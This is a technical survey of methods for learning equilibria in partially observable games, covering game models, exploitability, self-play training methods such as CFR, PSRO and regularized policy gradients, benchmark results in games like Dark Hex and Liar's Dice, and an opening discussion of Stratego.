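# Learning equilibria in partially observable games with offline training and online planning

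## The games, the equilibrium, and computing before or during play

In a partially observable game, each player sees only part of the situation. Poker players see their own cards and the cards on the table, and a drone hunting another drone sees what is in its camera's view. Good play in such games depends on what the other players may know and on how they would have acted if they knew it. It often requires some randomness too, because opponents can exploit predictable moves. Game theory's usual standard of good play is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

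A program can find such a strategy before real play begins, by playing many simulated games and storing what it learns, or during play, by working out a strategy for the current position. Many strong systems do both. The research comes partly from game theory, which developed its models on card and board games, and partly from reinforcement learning and robotics. These fields describe much the same situations in different terms.

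### States, trees and information sets

The model from the learning and robotics side is the partially observable stochastic game (POSG). Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods*, define one through these parts:

- a set of states S, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- for each player i, a set of actions Aⁱ and a set of observations Oⁱ;
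- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the players take the joint action a in state s;
- an observation rule Zⁱ(oⁱ | s, a, s′), the probability that player i then observes oⁱ;
- a reward rⁱ(s, a) for each player;
- a prior b₀, the probability of each starting state.

A horizon sets the number of steps, and a discount factor may make later rewards count for less. In poker, the state includes both players' hands and the order of the undealt cards, and the shuffle determines the prior. Each player observes their own cards, the shared cards and every bet. Players cannot base their actions on the state itself, only on the history of their own actions and observations. A strategy (or policy) maps each such history to a probability for every available action.

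Game theorists usually describe the same situations as an extensive-form game, a tree whose branches are moves and chance events and whose leaves give the final payoffs. Becker and Sunberg list three differences from a POSG. Players move one after another instead of at the same time. Payoffs come only at the end, not at every step. The modeller groups together the points that a player cannot tell apart, rather than including observations in the tree.

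A partially observable stochastic game (POSG) can be translated mechanically into an extensive-form game, and usually back again. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) shows that "unrolling" a POSG, with a separate node for every sequence of events, yields an extensive-form game. Simultaneous moves become successive moves that the later player does not see. Every extensive-form game can also be derived from some POSG, provided that the players forget nothing they once knew (perfect recall) and can keep track of time. The tree is usually far larger than the POSG because a state appears in it once for every route by which players can reach it. The classical tree also records what a player knows only at that player's own turns, so it does not show which information is public, meaning that everybody received it in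 plain view of everybody else. Search methods for poker use the distinction between public and private information to divide the game. Kovařík and colleagues therefore recommend a slightly richer POSG that splits observations into private and public parts.

An information set contains all the histories of a game that a player cannot tell apart because they leave the player with the same record of actions and observations. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has just looked at their two cards faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. These all belong to the same information set, so the player must use the same strategy against all of them.

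### Equilibrium and exploitability

A pure strategy always puts all its probability on a single action, and a mixed strategy chooses actions at random with set probabilities. Textbooks often reserve "mixed" for a lottery over complete plans and use "behavioural" for randomising afresh at each decision, but the two are equivalent under perfect recall. A best response is a strategy that does best against fixed strategies of the other players. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies.

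*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a variant of matching pennies as an illustration. The game is small enough to solve by hand. Two players each secretly choose Heads or Tails, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount in the table.

| | Player 2 plays Heads | Player 2 plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays Heads | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays Tails | 0 | 2 |

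No pair of pure strategies is stable here. Player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ, so one of them always has a reason to switch. If player 1 plays Heads with probability x, player 1 earns x on average when player 2 plays Heads and 2(1 − x) when player 2 plays Tails. Player 2 will choose whichever is smaller, so player 1 does best by making them equal. Setting x = 2(1 − x) gives x = 2/3 and a payoff of 2/3 either way.

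Player 2's calculation is similar. If player 2 plays Heads with probability y, player 1 earns an average of y from Heads or 2(1 − y) from Tails, and will choose the larger. Player 2 minimizes this larger amount by setting y = 2/3, which makes both amounts 2/3. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 2/3, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from averaging more, so the value of the game is 2/3. In the only equilibrium, both players play Heads with probability 2/3.

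Matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and the neat agreement between the two calculations holds for all finite games of this sort. Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye (2026), in *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs*, state it for POSGs. A finite zero-sum POSG with a fixed number of steps unrolls into a finite tree with perfect recall, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. Writing J(π¹, π²) for player 1's expected total reward,

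max over π¹ of min over π² of J(π¹, π²) = min over π² of max over π¹ of J(π¹, π²).

An equilibrium strategy thus secures the value of the game against anybody, even an opponent who has read the strategy in advance.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best response. In the pennies game, a player 1 who tosses a fair coin earns only 1/2 against an opponent who always plays Heads, so the fair coin has an exploitability of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. "Always Heads" earns nothing against Tails, so its exploitability is 2/3. Equilibrium strategies have an exploitability of zero. Some papers report NashConv, which *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines as the sum over all players of what each could gain by deviating. In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv equals the sum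 of the two players' exploitabilities.

An equilibrium is a weaker guide to play when a game has more than two players or payoffs that are not strictly opposed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, object that a game can have many equilibria with no clear way to choose one, and that an equilibrium gives no advice for dealing with players who depart from it. Having many equilibria is harmless in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium strategy secures the same value. The second objection still has some force there, because an equilibrium strategy guards against losses but does not adapt to an opponent's weaknesses.

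### Why a belief needs a strategy

For a single decision-maker, hidden information is a manageable problem. The standard tool is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states, and the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a POSG with one player. As Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, set out, an agent that takes action a and observes z revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

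b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here O(z | s′, a) is the probability of the observation. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the old belief and the rules of the environment. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the decision, so the agent can plan from b alone.

This formula is incomplete when there is a second player, because the next state also depends on that player's action, which may have been hidden. The update therefore needs a probability for each action the other player could have taken. In a POSG, as Becker and Sunberg explain, the distribution over states given one player's history depends on the other players' policies, which the solver is still trying to find.

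The tiger game, a standard example in the POMDP literature, shows how much another player's strategy can affect the best action. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 and points to the correct side 85% of the time. A lone player who starts at even odds and hears two growls from the left should believe with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add a second player, and the tiger's position is randomized again whenever anybody opens a door. (Their version also has creaking doors as a partial clue, which this calculation leaves out.) If the other player is certain to have opened a door just before the second growl, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is, and the probability drops to 0.85. In the last round, opening a door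 is better than listening only if this probability is above 0.9. The same two growls therefore justify opening a door in the first case but not in the second, and the difference is due only to the other player's strategy.

The probability that the other player opened a door depends on the growls that player heard and how far they trust them, which depends in turn on how likely they think it is that the first player opened a door. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes the game theorist John Harsanyi, who called this problem an "infinite regress of reciprocal expectations". A first-order belief is about what the other player will do. A second-order belief is about both that and what the other player believes about one's own choice, and the series has no natural end. Even in a finite game, second-order beliefs range over a continuum, because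 they assign probabilities to probability distributions.

One way to deal with the regress is to cut it off at a finite level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's interactive POMDP begins with level-0 players, who treat everybody else as noise in the environment. Level-1 players hold beliefs about level-0 players, and so on up to a chosen level l. With at most M models at each level, solving the problem means solving on the order of Mˡ POMDPs. A player at any finite level can also fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. A player without a limit would need a model of the opponent's model of that same player, which leads to a self-reference problem that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare to Gödel's theorem. Becker and Sunberg also object that a recursion of POMDPs cannot compute an equilibrium that exists only in mixed strategies, as in matching pennies, because a POMDP always has at least one optimal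 deterministic policy. This criticism is fair if the aim is an equilibrium, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi wanted the best reply to the behaviour a player expects.

The alternative is to compute all the players' strategies together. Given a candidate strategy for every player, the rules of the game determine a single probability distribution over the hidden state and all the players' histories, so the solver doesn't need to track beliefs about beliefs. Escudie and colleagues use this distribution, which they call the occupancy state. Neither player can observe it, but a planner that computes both strategies can update it at each step, much as a lone agent updates a belief. A serious drawback is that its number of entries grows exponentially with the length of the game. It also changes whenever the candidate strategies change. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable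 Markov Games* (2026) removes that dependence by assumption. Its conversion to a game over beliefs requires the distribution of hidden information, given what is public, to be the same whatever strategies the players use. Poker does not meet this condition, because what a large bet reveals about a hand depends on how often the player bluffs.

Even a correct belief does not determine how to play. In a version of the pennies game where player 2 chooses first and covers the coin, player 1 faces two possible states, and the probability p that the coin shows Heads is player 2's strategy. Calling Heads earns p and calling Tails earns 2(1 − p), so Heads is better when p is above 2/3 and Tails when it is below. If player 1 works out the equilibrium, fixes the belief at p = 2/3 and plans from there, Heads earns 2/3, Tails earns 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and any mixture earns the same. As Kubicek and colleagues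 point out, every strategy is optimal in this problem, including "always Heads", so a planner has no basis for choosing the equilibrium mixture over any other.

Player 2 can exploit "always Heads" by switching to Tails, which leaves player 1 with 0. Player 1's strategy has given up the entire value of the game, even though the belief was accurate for an equilibrium opponent and the reply was optimal given that belief. The 2/3 mixture is right because of the other choices player 2 could have made, and fixing the belief removes those choices from the calculation. Methods that compute a new strategy during play can restore them with a gadget, an artificial extra choice for the opponent at the start of the position. Chess programs don't have this problem because the best move in a chess position doesn't depend on how the opponent got there.

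### Before play and during play

Offline training computes a strategy before play for all the situations that may come up, while online planning computes one during play for the current situation, alternating between planning and acting. Ross and colleagues draw this distinction for POMDPs and discuss the trade-offs. Offline solvers often needed more than an hour for large problems, and a small change in the environment could require hours or days of recomputing. An online planner considers only the current belief and possible futures over a short horizon, so it can adapt immediately to a new goal, but it has to answer within the time available for a move. Ross and colleagues favoured combining the two, using a rough offline solution to guide the online search and estimate what lies beyond its horizon. In game-playing programs, the strategy computed in advance is often called a blueprint.

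The requirements differ too. Offline training normally needs a fast and accurate simulator, and according to Li and colleagues, the leading methods draw millions to billions of sample games from it. It also needs a compact way to store a strategy for situations too numerous to list, usually a neural network. The finished strategy maps a player's own history directly to action probabilities, so the player need not track a belief during the game. Online planning can in principle start with no preparation, but it needs a model of the game that it can run forward quickly and a distribution over the histories that may have led to the present position. That distribution again depends on the players' strategies. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (Krusniak, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which plans for robots without prior training, assumes, among other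 things, that the game is fully specified and that all costs and transitions are public.

Exploitability is a good measure of a stored strategy, but it can mislead when an algorithm computes its strategy during play. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with another version of matching pennies. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. After player 1's hidden move, a public chance event puts player 2 in one of two situations. Player 2's strategy is an equilibrium strategy whenever its probabilities of Heads in the two situations average one half. Suppose an algorithm playing as player 2 chooses Heads in whichever situation it meets first, remembers this, and chooses Tails in the other. Querying it for both situations gives Heads in one and Tails in the other, which is a strategy with zero exploitability.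 But the algorithm's first move is always Heads, so player 1 can be certain of winning the first match by playing Heads.

Šustr and colleagues therefore judge an online algorithm by its average reward over repeated matches against the worst possible opponent. They call it ε-sound if it always does at least as well as some fixed strategy within ε of equilibrium. Online Outcome Sampling, a search method, was highly exploitable in two small games, although its inventors had described it as guaranteed to converge to equilibrium with more search time.

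In machine learning, "offline" also has an unrelated meaning: learning from a fixed dataset of recorded play, without a simulator. Li and colleagues give the example of a table-tennis player who prepares for an unfamiliar opponent by watching that opponent's old matches. Equilibria are especially hard to learn this way because nobody can verify a proposed equilibrium unless the records cover both good play and every deviation from it that might do better. In *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen and Wellman (2026) tested COffeE-PSRO on 500 to 2,000 recorded rounds of a bargaining game. The method trains several models of the game on the data and penalises strategies that lead to situations where the models' predictions differ. Writers in this field use "online" for training with a simulator, so a method can be called online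 even though all of its computing happens before play.

Both offline and online methods also depend on whether the states, observations and actions are discrete or continuous, which can differ for each of the three. In poker with whole-chip bets, all three are discrete. In a pursuit across open ground, the positions may be continuous while the players choose among eight headings and observe only whether they can see each other. A noisy range finder would make the observations continuous too, and letting the players steer in any direction would make the actions continuous. Kovařík and colleagues' definitions allow all of these cases, whereas Ross and colleagues assume finite sets throughout.

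Continuous states, observations and actions each cause a different problem. With continuous states, the expected reward after a given history is an integral over all possible states, which Becker and Sunberg describe as generally intractable to compute exactly, although samples can approximate it. With continuous observations, a player almost never has the same history twice, so a table with one row per information set is useless. With continuous actions, a player no longer has the finite list of options that many equilibrium methods work through at each decision.

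## How trained methods compare in games with exact best responses

Four main families of methods learn an equilibrium before play in games with discrete actions: fictitious play, double oracle, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) and regularized policy gradients. For a long time, researchers could not compare the neural-network versions of these methods properly, because most games with computable exact best responses were too small to need a neural network. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) partly addressed this problem with five games that have millions of information sets each.

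### Why plain self-play goes in circles

The simplest approach is to let an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm play against itself. A policy gradient method estimates how well each action does and shifts probability towards the better ones. This steadily increases the expected reward in a fixed environment, but in a game, each player's shift changes which actions are better for the other.

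The biased pennies game, in which two Heads pay player 1 one unit and two Tails pay two, is enough to show the trouble. If player 1 plays Heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y, player 1 earns xy + 2(1 − x)(1 − y) on average. The slope of this payoff is 3y − 2 in x and 3x − 2 in y. Player 1 climbs and player 2 descends, so a step of size η gives

x ← x + η(3y − 2), y ← y − η(3x − 2).

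Both slopes are zero at the equilibrium, x = y = 2/3, but the steps move away from it. With η = 0.1 and a start at x = y = 0.5, (x, y) moves to (0.45, 0.55), then (0.415, 0.615), then about (0.40, 0.69). By then y has passed 2/3, which makes Heads the better choice for player 1, so x starts to rise. Once x passes 2/3, y starts to fall, and the cycle repeats. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 9η², so here the distance grows by about 4.4% per step and the players spiral outwards until they reach the limits of 0 and 1. With infinitely small steps, they would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

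*NashDreamer* (2026) notes that the same cycling occurs in sequential games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues warn that naive self-play can end in a maximally exploitable policy. Algorithms that always choose the action with the highest estimated value have a more basic problem, since they cannot represent a two-thirds mixture.

### Averaging past strategies

The players never settle on the circle, but each player's average over a full lap is exactly 2/3. Similarly, three of the four families of methods let the current strategy keep changing and take their answer from a mixture of all the strategies played so far.

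In each round of fictitious play, a player computes a best response to the average of all earlier strategies and adds it to that average. To play the average, a player draws one past strategy at random before the game and uses it throughout. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates the best response and the average with two neural networks. The best-response network learns action values from recent play, and the average network learns to imitate the actions that the best-response network has chosen over the whole run. By default, players follow the best response in a tenth of their training games and the average in the rest.

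Double oracle also adds best responses one at a time, but it weights them more cleverly. Its neural version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

1. Play the stored policies against each other to estimate a table of payoffs (1,000 games per entry by default).
2. Solve that table as a small one-shot game, which gives an equilibrium mixture of stored policies.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning as a best response to the opponent's mixture.
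4. Add the new policy to the store.

In the pennies game, suppose that both players start with only "always Heads". Player 2's best response is "always Tails", and player 1's best response to that is also "always Tails". The table now contains the complete game, and its solution is the 2/3 mixture. Larger games may need very many policies before the stored set covers all the strategies that matter. Every round of NFSP or PSRO also involves solving a full reinforcement learning problem, at least approximately.

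CFR avoids best responses. It keeps a running total, for each action at each information set, of how much better that action would have done than the strategy in use. Let qᵗ(s, a) be the counterfactual value of action a at information set s in round t. This is the expected payoff from choosing a there and following the current strategy afterwards, summed over the histories in s, with each history weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent bring it about. The player's own probability of getting to s stays out of the weight, so CFR can correct a decision even if the current strategy avoids it. Let vᵗ(s) be the same quantity for the current mixture of actions. The regret update is

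Rᵗ(s, a) = Rᵗ⁻¹(s, a) + qᵗ(s, a) − vᵗ(s),

and the next strategy plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

πᵗ⁺¹(s, a) = max(Rᵗ(s, a), 0) / Σ_b max(Rᵗ(s, b), 0).

If no regret is positive, the player chooses uniformly. In the pennies game, both players therefore choose uniformly in round 1, so Heads is worth 1/2 to player 1, Tails is worth 1 and the mixture is worth 3/4. Player 1's regrets are −1/4 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, so player 1 always plays Tails in round 2. By the same calculation, player 2 always plays Heads. Player 1 then earns 0 in round 2, but would have earned 1 with Heads. Player 1's total regrets become 3/4 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails, so player 1 plays Heads with probability 3/4 in round 3. The current strategy keeps jumping, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average strategy over all rounds converges to an equilibrium.

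Rudolph and colleagues call CFR the gold standard for games that fit in a table, but it is harder to combine with neural networks. A program that cannot visit every information set has to sample games, and the direct way to correct for sampling is to divide each result by the probability of drawing that line of play. A line with a one-in-a-thousand chance is then weighted a thousandfold when it comes up, and networks learn badly from such erratic numbers. ESCHER, a method from 2023, removes these weights by training one network to estimate the value of complete histories and computing regrets from it. However, it must gather its experience with uniformly random moves, which may seldom reach the positions that matter. Like other forms of CFR, it also needs a way to extract the average strategy, so it trains a separate policy network.

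### Pulling towards a magnet

Regularized policy gradients make the current strategy itself settle down, so there is no average to extract. At each decision, the player maximizes the expected value minus a weight times the divergence from a reference strategy, the magnet:

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ), where KL(π, ρ) = Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)).

Here ρ is the magnet and α is the weight. The KL divergence is zero when the two strategies are the same and grows as they move apart. The solution has π(a) proportional to ρ(a)·exp(q(a)/α), so a small change in values shifts the strategy slightly instead of making it jump from one action to another, which reduces cycling as the players respond to each other.

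Regularization also changes where the players settle. With a fair coin as the magnet and α = 1, the pennies players settle at x ≈ 0.48 and y ≈ 0.64, and player 1's strategy has an exploitability of about 0.19. With α = 0.1, they settle at 0.641 and 0.686, and the exploitability is 0.026. *The Harder Path* (2026), which studies repeated one-shot games where players observe only their own sampled losses, describes the same trade-off. A larger weight speeds up convergence, but the upper bound on the regularized solution's exploitability grows in proportion to the weight.

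One remedy is to reduce α during training. Another is to move the magnet. Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new magnet and starts again. In the pennies game with α = 0.1, using (0.641, 0.686) as the new magnet leads to about (0.669, 0.671), which cuts player 1's exploitability from 0.026 to under 0.005. R-NaD builds the penalty into the rewards. As Kubicek and colleagues write it out, player i's reward r becomes

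r − α log(πᵢ/ρᵢ) + α log(π₋ᵢ/ρ₋ᵢ),

where −i is the opponent. Each player gains what the other pays in penalties, so the game remains zero-sum.

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) keeps the penalty in the policy update and adds the term −(1/η)·KL(π, πₜ), which limits how far one update moves the policy from its current value πₜ. With a fixed magnet, MMD converges to a quantal response equilibrium, where players favour better actions without choosing them exclusively. As *NashDreamer* points out, some exploitability therefore always remains.

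Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a much older general-purpose algorithm, has nearly the same components. It raises expected value, limits each update by clipping, and usually includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. For a uniform magnet over n actions, KL(π, ρ) equals log n minus the entropy, so the entropy bonus is equivalent to the magnet penalty up to a constant. Rudolph and colleagues inferred that PPO, which the literature had treated mainly as a weak baseline, should work in these games if tuned properly.

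Magnets help even when the equilibrium needs no mixing. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) reports three one-shot games with a pure equilibrium that ordinary gradient descent fails to reach. Adding magnet regularization reduced exploitability by at least a factor of ten, though it stayed fairly high in one game because tiny deviations in that game cause large losses.

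### What has a convergence proof

Kubicek and colleagues explain that the earlier guarantees for R-NaD and MMD apply to strategies written as probabilities of complete plans or of sequences of actions. A neural policy instead gives probabilities one decision at a time, which makes the payoff harder to optimize. For example, a player who bets with probability p and later bets again with probability q follows the whole sequence with probability pq. Against a fixed opponent, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of sequences, but it contains products such as pq when written in terms of the separate decisions. Gradient methods can get stuck on functions with such products.

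Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved that at least one of the strategies produced during training comes close to a regularized equilibrium. That leaves open which one. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved it for the final strategy, and with a number of updates that is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ϵ, where ϵ is the permitted distance from equilibrium. They assume that:

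- the game is a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall;
- the players update in turn, with step sizes that make one of them learn faster;
- a regularizer applies at every decision along the way;
- every action keeps at least a small minimum probability;
- at the start of each training game, each player tosses a biased coin, and on heads picks one of their own information sets at random and plays the actions that lead to it;
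- the policy is a table, holding either the probabilities themselves or scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities.

The proof uses the hidden linear structure. The exploration rule and the minimum probabilities keep every part of the game reachable, so the conversion between sequence probabilities and decision probabilities is well behaved in both directions. Regularization makes the payoff strongly concave in the sequence probabilities. Together, these properties give a Polyak–Łojasiewicz-type inequality, which bounds a player's shortfall from the best available payoff by a constant times the squared size of the gradient. A player is therefore at a global optimum wherever the gradient is zero, even though the payoff is not concave in the decision probabilities.

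This is the best theoretical support so far for how people train these policies. One of the three versions the theorem covers, natural policy gradient, is a close relative of PPO, but the theorem doesn't cover PPO with a neural network. Its polynomial bound may also be far too large to be useful in a game with billions of states. Kalogiannis and Farina tested natural policy gradient on four small games, including Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with 936 information sets, and it reduced exploitability about as well as CFR and MMD did.

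### Seven thousand training runs

Rudolph and colleagues wanted games that take minutes or hours to train on but have far more information sets than a learner can visit repeatedly. In their version of Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players make rising claims about all four dice until one calls the other a liar. The other four games are Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, each played under two sets of rules, and all of them hide the opponent's moves. In Dark Hex, the players try to connect opposite edges of a 3 × 3 board of hexagons. A player who tries an occupied cell must choose another under the classical rules and loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules. A win counts 1 and a loss −1.

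| Game | States | Information sets | Value for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Exact exploitability is feasible to compute because the calculation runs over sequences of a player's own actions rather than over states, which makes the representation about a thousand times smaller than the game tree. If the vectors x and y hold the two players' sequence probabilities, the expected payoff is xᵀAy for a fixed matrix A. With y fixed, the product Ay gives the value of every sequence available to player 1. The program then works backwards from the last decisions, taking the best action at each information set and passing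 its value up, until it reaches the start of the game and has the best-response value. A is still too large to store, so the program generates its entries as needed, splitting the work by the opening moves. The calculation takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware. OpenSpiel, the standard software library, ran out of memory on all five games.

Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods: NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER, R-NaD, and three generic policy gradient methods (PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient, or PPG, a variant of PPO). All used the same network size. For each combination of method and game, they drew 50 hyperparameter settings at random around the defaults, multiplying or dividing most values by up to eight, and trained each setting three times for 10 million steps. This took 5,250 tuning runs. They then trained the best five settings for each combination ten more times with new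 random seeds, which added 1,750 evaluation runs. In total, the runs used more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability, at roughly similar levels. R-NaD and NFSP matched them in a few cases but were usually more exploitable. PSRO did badly almost everywhere, and in Abrupt Dark Hex at least half its tuning settings ended fully exploitable. Its occasional successes came in classical Dark Hex, where some runs found an equilibrium. That game is unusual because the first player has a deterministic winning strategy, so a learner can play perfectly without learning to randomize. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. Matches between the trained policies produced much the same ranking.

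The entropy settings help explain why PPO had looked so weak before. The best average results came with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in seven popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01, so someone who ran PPO with those defaults would have seen it fail.

The result applies to neural learners, not to CFR in general. In a check against earlier work, MMD had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex after 10 million steps. Discounted CFR, a tabular variant that gives less weight to old regrets, reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 after 512 rounds. Tabular fictitious play was still at 0.10 and 0.19. When the table fits in memory and the rules are available, CFR remains far more precise than any of the neural methods.

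### What changes in larger games

Rudolph and colleagues are careful about how far their ranking extends. Four of the five games resemble each other, and NFSP and PSRO ran in their original forms although dozens of later variants exist. In preliminary experiments all the methods were still improving after 10 million steps, so a longer contest might have ended differently. The defaults were another possible advantage. The generic methods started from an entropy coefficient that earlier work on MMD had found effective, partly in the same games, while many of NFSP's defaults came from Leduc hold'em. (ESCHER's came mostly from Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a larger Dark Hex, so its failure is harder to explain this way.)

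In larger games, where exact best responses can't be computed, researchers compare programs by playing them against each other. These matches can mislead because A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A. R-NaD was not among the best methods in this benchmark, but it had already reached expert level in Stratego, a far larger game. *Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a game with continuous actions, a solver built around the form of the equilibrium clearly outperformed PPO, MMD and R-NaD. The benchmark is good evidence for trying tuned policy gradients first in discrete games of moderate length. It can't be used to predict how the methods would rank in games with hundreds of moves, where noisy feedback and exploration become bigger problems.

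Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the noise to a standard component of PPO. PPO updates a policy using the advantage of each action taken, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) computes this from a critic, a network that estimates the value V(s) of each state. It adds up the changes in expected return at each step, r + V(s′) − V(s), over the rest of the game, usually with declining weights. Some of these changes arise only from which action a player happened to draw from a mixed strategy. In a single-agent problem, that randomness fades as the policy becomes nearly deterministic, but it persists at a mixed equilibrium because players continue to randomize.

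In ordinary matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, both players toss fair coins at equilibrium and every state before the end has a value of 0. If player 1 plays Heads, the true advantage is 0. But player 2's coin then produces a payoff of 1 or −1, so GAE with undiminished weights returns 1 or −1, even with a perfect critic. Fan and Farina's alternative, Q-boosting, uses a critic that estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action. The surprise becomes r + V(s′) − Q(s, a), where V(s′) is the average of Q over all the actions the policy might choose next. With a perfect critic, every surprise is 0, and so is the estimate. A real critic makes errors, so Q-boosting replaces sampling noise with noise from the critic. Fan and Farina prove that this helps if the critic is accurate enough.

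They compared the resulting algorithm, VRPO, with two forms of PPO and with MMD and PPG on three of the benchmark games. Their version of Liar's Dice has 52.4 million information sets, over three times as many as in the earlier comparison. The tuned baselines already beat the results Rudolph and colleagues had reported. VRPO's exploitability was lower still, by more than 15% in every game, with about 5% more computation.

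For games too large to compute exact best responses, Fan and Farina had to rely on matches. VRPO beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program for the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, by 0.152 ± 0.004 points per game over 100,000 duplicate deals. Against Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, without any search during play. Fan and Farina do not call that a decisive win. Discrete actions make their method easier to train because Q-boosting averages over every available action at each step. Even so, this was practical in Dou Dizhu only after they broke each play of cards into smaller choices, which reduced the longest list of actions from 27,472 to 35. With continuous actions, the program would have to approximate an integral instead of computing a sum.

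Exploration is a separate problem, because random early play in a long game may never reach the situations where strategy matters. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start a fraction β of training games from positions in recorded play (*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*). The learner doesn't copy actions from the recordings, so the recorded players must handle the game's mechanics competently but don't need good strategy.

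One experiment measured exact exploitability in Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards, and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, both modified so that each action took many steps. To bet, for instance, a player had to walk across a grid to the right square in 10 or 20 steps, with no time to spare, and forfeited if it missed the square. The walking doesn't affect the strategy, so a program can convert the finished policy back to the small game and measure its exploitability there. In Goofspiel with 10-step walks, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6. With 20-step walks, it learned essentially nothing and stayed at about 6. Training from recorded positions still converged at both lengths. The recordings came from 1,000 games by a scripted player that chose its actions at random and always walked correctly, which is more convenient than most human data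 would be.

Starting training in the middle of a game can cause errors when information is private, because beliefs no longer depend on the other player's strategy. If every training game starts after player 1 has made a secret choice, the recordings determine how often each choice occurs, and player 2 learns to respond to the recorded players rather than to an opponent who can adapt. Lanier and colleagues built a small game to provoke this error, and with β = 1 the exploitability stayed above 0.7 even without any walking. Their remedy is to start only half the games from recordings and to give the policy an extra input that marks the type of start. In real play this input is set to "normal start", so the policy uses beliefs it learned from complete games while still benefiting from skills it learned in the others. This lowered exploitability in the test game. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed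 little sign of the bias even without this remedy.

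## Self-play training and added search in Stratego

Stratego is a two-player board wargame in which each side hides what its pieces are. Before play, each player arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows of a ten-by-ten board. One piece is the Flag, several are Bombs that cannot move, and the rest have ranks from Spy up to Marshal. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two pieces are, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Capturing the enemy Flag wins the game.

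A Stratego player can see where every enemy piece stands, but not what it is until it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, put the number of possible arrangements at over 10³³, compared with 1,326 private hands in Texas hold'em. This difference is a particular problem for online planning, because the search methods that succeeded in poker start from public information and work out a strategy for every private hand a player might hold. Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, point out that this work grows with the amount of hidden information, and that in a game with no public information it would mean solving the whole game.

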